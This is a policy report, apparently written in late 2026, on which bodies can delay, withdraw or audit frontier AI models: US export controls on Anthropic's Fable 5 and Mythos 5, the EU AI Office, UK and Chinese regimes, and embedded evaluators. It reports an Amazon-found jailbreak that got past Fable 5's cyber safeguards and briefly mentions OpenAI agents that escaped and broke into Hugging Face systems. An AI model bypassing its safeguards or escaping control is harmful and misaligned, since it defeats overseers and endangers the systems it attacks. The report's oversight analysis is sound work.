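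A more basic objection is that using a model over the internet may not be an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. In January the House passed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests many members thought Commerce lacked that power.

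Commerce could reply that access may give away some of the technology, because users can distil a model from its answers. But the regulations exclude compiled programs from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct their source code. As the Harvard Law Review argues, it would be odd to treat the chance of distillation more strictly than that. Commerce could also reply that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein considers this arguable, but the letter named the models, not a category of answer.

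No court has decided between these arguments. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future challenge would also be hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies. A company would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution, or else ask the department to reconsider.

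#### How the restriction ended

Lutnick loosened the restriction in stages. In a letter of 26 June, he let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 without a licence but reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. He later withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The shutdown lasted 19 days by De Mooy's count.

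In return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to the letter of 26 June as reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). An authority that can withdraw models can thus gain influence over how a company releases them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider how the suspension affects companies' compliance with the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409.

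Export control would be a weaker tool against an open-weight model, because the regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public.

### California, New York and federal pre-emption

California's frontier AI act, SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state's attorney general can seek fines in court. The act gives neither the attorney general nor the emergency office the power to delay a model's release or take it off the market.

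New York came closer to creating a power to stop releases. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended act drops the prohibition and relies on developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours. It creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

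Both acts could lose force through pre-emption, the principle that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, as Ropes & Gray recounts. Neither step cancels a state law, which would take an act of Congress, a federal rule with a basis in statute, or a court judgment. Executive Order 14409 doesn't deal with state AI laws directly, so taking part in the federal review does not excuse a company from submitting California's report.

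### The European Union's AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the European Commission sole power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. Developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August 2026.

The act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. It must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A developer that meets these duties can put the model on the European market without waiting for the AI Office to approve it.

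Enforcement normally starts with a demand for documents. If the documents are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if officials need to investigate a systemic risk, the AI Office can evaluate the model. It can require the developer to provide access to the model through the company's servers or access to the source code. The act creates a scientific panel of independent experts that can prompt an investigation by issuing a "qualified alert".

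Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises from that dialogue binding.

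The act puts no general time limit on an evaluation or a withdrawal. The developer has a right to be heard before a decision, and can challenge it in the EU's courts within two months. The decision stays in force during the challenge unless a judge suspends it. A contested withdrawal could therefore keep a model off the European market for a long time, even if the developer eventually won.

No order to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model appears to be public. This is weak evidence of reluctance to issue one, since the power was four months old in early December 2026 and a company might change a model during the dialogue without a formal order. For now, the AI Office has much more formal authority than CAISI but a much shorter public record of testing models.

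### Britain's testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It has no statutory right to see a model, set conditions for its release or delay the release. Developers let it test their models under voluntary agreements, and can stop doing so. AISI issues no binding decisions, so companies have nothing to appeal.

AISI nevertheless gets access to important models. In 2024 it tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, jointly with its American counterpart. In April 2026, British counterparts of the NSA said they had access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model through AISI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). AISI's findings can influence a release if the developer takes them seriously. If AISI found a severe danger and the developer disagreed, it could warn ministers, who would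 need powers under another law to intervene.

### China's filing procedure

China has a working system of approval before release. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes general-purpose chatbots open to the public. The measures do not apply to a model that a company only develops or uses internally.

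In China, a company that needs a filing (*bei'an*) is not supposed to open its service to the public until the regulator accepts the filing. The filing therefore works as a licence, although the Chinese word ordinarily suggests notifying an authority. The company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which reviews the application and passes it to the national office. In the application, the company describes its training data and safeguards and reports the results of its own tests.

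A technical standard from February 2024 specified those tests. Companies had to keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from political content to discrimination. In a sample of 1,000 answers, at least 90% had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample of questions it should answer. The last rule discouraged companies from making their models refuse nearly everything in order to pass. A national standard replaced the technical standard in November 2025.

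The approval procedure delayed the public release of Baidu's Ernie Bot. Baidu introduced it to invited users in March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after obtaining approval. By the end of 2024 the regulator had accepted 302 services. That total does not show how many applications the regulator rejected, or how many companies changed a model to gain acceptance.

An app that calls a model already on the register can use a simpler local registration, so its regulator relies on the earlier review. The Interim Measures set no deadline for deciding on a filing, and approval often takes months. A company can seek review under China's general administrative law, but a developer that depends on the regulator's goodwill has good reason not to. After launch, authorities can order corrections or suspend a service. They can also have a foreign service blocked within China if it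 breaks the rules.

The procedure mainly screens what a chatbot tells the public, and much of the standard concerns political content. It shows that a government can require approval before release while hundreds of services still reach the market, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system would catch a model capable of sophisticated cyberattacks.

### Powers on paper and in use

| Authority and legal basis | Trigger | Power | Time limit | Appeal | Use by December 2026 |
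|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and partner agencies: Executive Order 14409 | Score on a classified benchmark | Label a model; test it if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before partners get access | None in the order | Framework complete; extent of testing not public |
| US Commerce Department: export-control law | Finding of a national-security risk | Require a licence for foreign access | None | Reconsideration by the department; narrow grounds in court | Two Anthropic models in June 2026 |
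| California: SB 53 | Release of a covered model, or an incident | Require reports; seek fines | 15 days or 24 hours for incident reports | Defence in court | In force since January 2026 |
| New York: amended RAISE Act | Covered model or incident | Require reports; seek fines | 72 hours for incident reports | Defence in court | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| European Commission and AI Office: AI Act | Suspected breach or systemic risk | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall | No general limit | EU courts | No public withdrawal or recall order |
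| UK AISI: voluntary agreements | Developer's consent | Test and advise | As agreed | Not needed | Regular testing before release |
| Cyberspace Administration of China: Interim Measures | Launch of a covered public service | Withhold acceptance; suspend a service | No deadline for decision | Administrative review and courts | 302 services accepted by the end of 2024 |

### Reading the powers for one release

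Suppose an American developer with $5 billion in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations. It plans to give trusted partners access on 1 March 2027 and the public worldwide access on 1 April. It plans to run the model only on its own servers.

The developer's first legal deadline is to notify the European Commission, long before launch, because the model passes the EU's threshold after only a twentieth of its training. In the United States, the developer can ask whether the NSA considers the model covered. If so, it can offer access from 30 January, 30 days before the partners receive the model. CAISI and AISI can also test the model if the developer agrees. Even if all of these testers found the same serious flaw, none of them could hold the model back on its own authority.

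The US Commerce Department could delay or restrict a model's release by sending the developer a letter that forbids access by foreign nationals. The developer would then have to apply for licences, limit the launch to verified Americans or postpone it. It could challenge the letter's legal basis, but would probably miss its launch date before a court ruled.

The developer needs an accepted filing to open the model to the Chinese public on 1 April, so it must start that process months earlier or leave China out of the launch. A refusal would not affect the launch anywhere else.

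On 1 April the developer publishes the reports that California and New York require. If it doesn't, it risks a fine, but the model stays available. From that day the AI Office can investigate a model on the European market and the Commission can order its withdrawal there, while the Commerce Department can still restrict foreign access. If a serious incident occurred in May, the developer would have to report it to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. It would also have to inform the AI Office without undue delay.

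If the developer had instead planned to publish the weights on 1 April, Commerce could still have held them back with a letter in February, but an order from Commerce or the Commission in May would have come too late.

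## Checking what auditors, professional bodies and advisory panels can require

An outside reviewer of a frontier model may be a nonprofit, a consultancy, a professional association or a panel of scientists. Its title is a poor guide to its power. A company can call a reviewer independent after picking it, paying it and deciding which staff it may interview. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking any outside checker what it sees, whether the company pays it and what happens when the two disagree. A fuller test has six questions:

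1. Who chooses the reviewer, and who can replace it?
2. Who pays it, and does it do other business with the company?
3. What may it see, and whom may it interview?
4. To whom does it report?
5. May it publish without the company's approval?
6. What must happen if it objects?

Reviewers can stop a release only if a binding rule prevents it from going ahead over their objections. Access to evidence still matters, because without it reviewers would have little idea when to object.

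### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

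- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company deals with what they find.

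The auditor therefore assesses the company's controls. An auditor could correctly conclude that the monitoring works well when it has just detected a dangerous model. The accord gives the auditor no part in deciding whether to release that model.

The accord had no timetable, but CNA reported that the White House announced one on 3 December, after officials met the companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to have" a board committee meet by that date to review their compliance, which is a weaker promise than the others.

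The accord leaves most of the six questions to the companies. Each company picks its own auditor, since there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The word "hire" suggests that each company will also pay its auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, but the accord has no rule on what the auditor may see or publish. If the auditor objects, the committee is supposed to ensure a remedy, but it has no deadline and no duty to hold the model back in the meantime.

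The accord also carries no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. A company that publicly misdescribed its compliance might still face a deception claim under consumer-protection law, but for the false statement rather than the missing audit.

An auditor who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the board committee, so the accord's effect will depend on which committee each company chooses. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can already delay a launch, but Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no separate role in the company's release procedure.

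Companies have a mixed record on an earlier pledge of this kind. In late 2024 FedScoop asked 16 companies that had signed President Biden's 2023 voluntary commitments whether they would stick to them, and only some said yes. Its article, *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, also cites an MIT Technology Review assessment that found progress on security and on attacking models to expose their flaws, but less on public reporting. It was unclear how much of the progress was due to the pledge. The new accord sets dates, so it will at least be easy to see in January which companies have hired an auditor.

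The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. These meetings could produce the common audit method the accord lacks. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that such cooperation may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued the companies over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

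Anthropic and OpenAI had promised more than this two weeks before the accord. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and the finished models. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

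Anthropic started to carry out its promise on 15 October. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It will generally try to share it when a risk question justifies this. METR's other researchers, including those with separate Anthropic projects, cannot see the embedded team's work.

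Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can object publicly that a redaction goes too far, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. These terms are better for independent review than those discussed shortly before. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open.

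Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute.

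METR does not charge for its evaluations and is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free use of their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. By contrast, Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists independence from the company being evaluated as a requirement. A consultancy that expects to sell services alongside Anthropic for years will find it hard to meet that standard.

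#### What METR's objections have changed

METR's reports of 5 November show how much a company can redact. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish described the work behind them as separate from the embedded scheme, but Anthropic had similar redaction rights. METR studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

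In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who decide whether a deployment can go ahead. His argument may well be right, but outsiders have to rely on the word of someone whose decisions METR's evidence could call into question.

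METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. It concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the section cited a staff survey with a small sample and vaguely framed questions. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither objection had any automatic consequence under Anthropic's policy.

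SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in September that METR could not be a meaningful check because it had too few staff and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. The October terms partly answer this criticism. Six people with desks inside the company and a right to publish can find and expose a good deal, though no law requires Anthropic to keep them there.

### OpenAI's four agreements

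OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators get some of the resources its own researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data. Each evaluator has a limited task, and the terms differ between them.

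| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Anthropic can redact narrow categories of information |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological risks in the August report | Needs approval to publish |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model behaviour and resistance to attack | Anthropic pays, and has other business with its parent |
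| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Covers one training run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
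| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo negotiated detailed terms with OpenAI. Its team of six will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse too often.

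The agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI often approves the individual members of the evaluators' teams and can choose which employees they speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* praises the choice of evaluators but says they have far less access than an employee. It notes that the projects are short, that the evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and that no evaluator is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, which are easier to meet than Altman's promise.

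Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wrote that outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access that Altman had already promised. OpenAI had dismissed Balesni and two other researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make remaining staff more careful about what they tell an evaluator. Mowshowitz hopes that the pilots will lead to fuller access.

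OpenAI and Transluce plan a further assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how evaluation results inform OpenAI's release decisions. An evaluator with that information could tell outsiders whether a bad test result has ever held back a model.

### A trial of who should choose and pay the auditor

Unusually good evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the company they audit comes from industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and submit reports to the state pollution regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to new auditing rules and left the rest under the old ones.

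Under the new rules, the trial assigned each plant an auditor at random instead of letting the plant choose, and it paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of the measurements (called back-checks), so an auditor who invented a reading could be caught. In the second year, part of an auditor's pay depended on accuracy.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but back-checks showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly when the plant hadn't hired them, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from a few dishonest people. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21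 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

These results are evidence against letting each AI company hire its own auditor, as the accord does. An auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and leniency would matter most when a model is close to a danger threshold. The Gujarat rules suggest an alternative in which AI companies pay into a common fund, someone else assigns the evaluators, and a second team repeats some of their tests. METR runs on donations, so it doesn't depend on fees, but it still needs the company to invite it.

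The size of the Gujarat effect does not carry over to AI. Back-checks work because two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but evaluators still disagree about how to measure a model's tendency to deceive. A second team would also need access to secrets that companies are reluctant to share even once. Random assignment suited Gujarat, which had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors to rotate among them. With six AI companies and a handful of competent evaluators, it could easily give a group work outside its expertise, such as assigning biosecurity specialists to examine a training run.

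The plants in Gujarat also reported to a regulator that could punish them, which gave them a reason to clean up once auditors told the truth. Under the accord, honest audits would go to a company's own board instead. Because the trial changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once, it can't show how much a company would gain by adopting only one of the three changes.

### What professional bodies do

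Professions deal with the same pressure by making individuals risk losing the right to practise. A professional body with full powers admits members, sets standards, and disciplines or expels those who break them. In Britain the General Medical Council keeps the register of doctors, and a tribunal can suspend or remove a doctor, who then can't legally practise. American states license engineers, and only a licensed engineer may approve the plans for many public works. An engineer who refuses to approve an unsafe bridge therefore has some leverage, because the employer can't ask an unlicensed colleague to sign instead.

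Financial auditing is the closest comparison to auditing AI companies. Listed companies pay their own auditors, but since 2002 American law has required a committee of independent directors to appoint them, and a public oversight board inspects audit firms and can bar them from the work. An accounting firm generally cannot audit a listed company if the two run a business together. These rules will apply to Anthropic's accounts when its shares are listed. They will not apply to its safety evaluations, so its partnership with Accenture, which would disqualify a financial auditor, is lawful for a safety evaluator.

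Accountants' rules also cover personal ties. SE Gyges argues that METR staff would probably have to withdraw from work on Anthropic if they were held to accountants' standards of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In a field this small, a strict rule might exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work.

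AI developers have codes of ethics, but they do not have to join a professional body or hold a licence. The Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computer scientists, adopted its current code in 2018. Under the code, members should avoid harm and thoroughly evaluate the risks of their systems, and the association can expel a member who violates it. An expelled member can still train frontier models, because no employer or law requires membership. The United States once offered a licensing examination in software engineering, but the council that ran it stopped offering it after April 2019, by which time only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings.

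Some newer codes apply to models instead. In September, Microsoft AI published a draft code that prohibits its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that such a rule does not specify who decides to shut a model down.

AI auditing is beginning to develop some features of a profession. In 2025 ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, introduced a certificate in AI audit for people who already hold an audit qualification. ISACA can admit candidates and withdraw certificates, but an auditor can work without one. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 is used to certify organisations rather than people. It covers a company's procedures for managing AI, so a certificate is not evidence that any particular model is safe. A companion standard published in 2025 sets requirements for the firms that issue these certificates.

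Legislators have started to make some auditing compulsory. California created a process for validating AI auditors in laws signed in October 2026, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring. The FRONTIER Act before Congress also includes independent evaluation. Validation resembles admission to a profession, but it will have little effect unless companies must use validated auditors and bad auditors can lose that status. Even then, an auditor would need a further legal power to block a release.

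### Panels that can only raise the alarm

Under Article 90 of the AI Act, the European Union's scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the legal test for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission selects the panel's members, who must have relevant expertise and be independent of AI developers.

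After an alert, the Commission may investigate, but it doesn't have to. The panel has no right of its own to enter a company or examine a model, although it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. An alert could therefore lead to the Commission withdrawing a model, but the panel would make none of the decisions after the alert. The panel is more independent than an evaluator whom OpenAI approves, but would usually know less about the model.

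The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lacks even this link to a regulator. The General Assembly appoints its 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish assessments for governments. The panel cannot require anyone to give it evidence.

The panel's September brief dealt with the escaped OpenAI agents, which had also broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could control more capable systems. OpenAI's engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its importance until an audit in July. The panel had no right to inspect the company, so it could not have warned of the incident sooner.

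## Tracing four release decisions of 2026

The US government intervened in the release or testing of frontier models at least four times in 2026. For each case, this section covers who tested the model, who advised, who decided, on what legal basis, what reasons they published, how long the intervention lasted and who could appeal. The evidence is uneven. Some comes from official letters and testimony to Congress, some from companies describing their own conduct, and much of the rest from officials and company insiders who spoke to reporters anonymously.

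### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model only to selected organisations, which were to use it to find and repair flaws in their software. According to Fortune (2026), the partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft, along with roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic itself chose to limit access because it feared the model would make large-scale cyberattacks more likely.

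Later that month Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to roughly 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. On 29 April an administration official, speaking anonymously about private conversations, confirmed that the White House had told Anthropic it disagreed with the plan, according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Singapore.

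*U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news analysis from May, attributes the objection to national security and to doubt that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government. The second reason is an odd one for an overseer, because it concerns the government's interests as a customer. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that Amodei had met officials at the White House on 17 April, when the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was discussing additional partners with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

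The White House cited no legal power to limit the partner list and no test result to justify this. But Anthropic had reasons to avoid another dispute with the administration. In February President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts. Anthropic was challenging that label in court (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

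On 2 June, 34 days after the objection became public, Anthropic announced it was adding about 150 organisations, more than twice the number the White House had opposed. It said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had spent several weeks working with the government, existing partners and the security industry. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

The White House may have caused the delay, or Anthropic may have needed those weeks anyway to prepare for new partners. The programme soon grew despite the objection. There was no order for Anthropic to appeal, and the organisations waiting for access had no formal way to contest the delay.

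### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

#### The tests before launch

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect risky requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology and pass them to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it had withheld these capabilities from the public in April because it wanted better safeguards first, and that it now considered the safeguards robust enough. It had set the classifiers to err on the side of caution, and they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

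According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. But Anthropic disclosed at launch that AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

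Outside testers advised Anthropic, which made the release decision itself. Anthropic says in the system card, the technical report published with the models, that outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions. Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how a new model changes the company's risk assessment. Anthropic therefore knew of AISI's partial success when it released the model, as it was free to do.

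Accounts differ on whether the US government approved the launch. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval to deploy it, according to Freifeld. Administration officials complained to Axios that Anthropic had ignored the executive order of 2 June and released Fable 5 without explicit approval, as summarised in The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*.

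The order didn't require approval. Officials reportedly thought Anthropic should have waited for the clearinghouse, which the White House had not yet set up. One possible explanation is that the government's testers raised no objection and Anthropic took that as approval, while more senior officials expected to be asked separately. No official has confirmed this.

#### The bypass and the directive

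Researchers at Amazon then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past some of its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon had no formal part in overseeing the model, but it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on 11 June, according to a Politico report summarised in Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model*. One of Politico's sources said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

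Accounts of the next day differ. Administration officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to remove it, with no earlier word of a national-security threat. Both accounts could be true if the deadline came at the end of a day of talks about the bypass. The difference affects whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the problem first.

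Lutnick's export-control letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the launch. Its licence requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company withdrew both models for everyone.

#### The arguments for and against it

In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk of use by foreign military intelligence, according to Freifeld, whose agency saw a copy. News Times, drawing on the copy that Bloomberg saw, reports that he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

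David Sacks, no longer a White House official, gave a fuller defence, which Rozenshtein summarises. He said that the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and that officials imposed export controls only after Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to a Semafor report cited by Financial Express, the government also suspected that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though the basis for this suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never mentioned it.

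Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It said that no developer can yet make a model immune to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over one like this would stop nearly all frontier releases if governments applied the standard to everyone. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a transparent and fair process. It said this directive was neither transparent nor fair.

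Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later supported the argument about other models. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own much smaller Haiku 4.5, and all eight succeeded. The Decoder reported that more than 100 security specialists and technology executives also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They warned that the controls were taking a good tool away from defenders while Chinese models with downloadable weights were only months behind.

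The government's worry was still reasonable in principle. Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so an easy way around them could create the danger the company had described. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* makes this argument and says governments might well intervene over comparable risks from other technologies.

The disagreement is about how much the bypass unlocked. The public evidence favours Anthropic on this, particularly because outsiders can run the same comparison on other public models. It does not show that Fable 5's safeguards would have held against a better attack, and AISI's early progress is a reason to doubt that they would have. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not publish.

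Some observers suspected a political motive. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive. Kahn reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he couldn't tell whether officials were singling out Anthropic or were just extreme about national security. Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon makes the suspicion plausible but doesn't refute the security argument.

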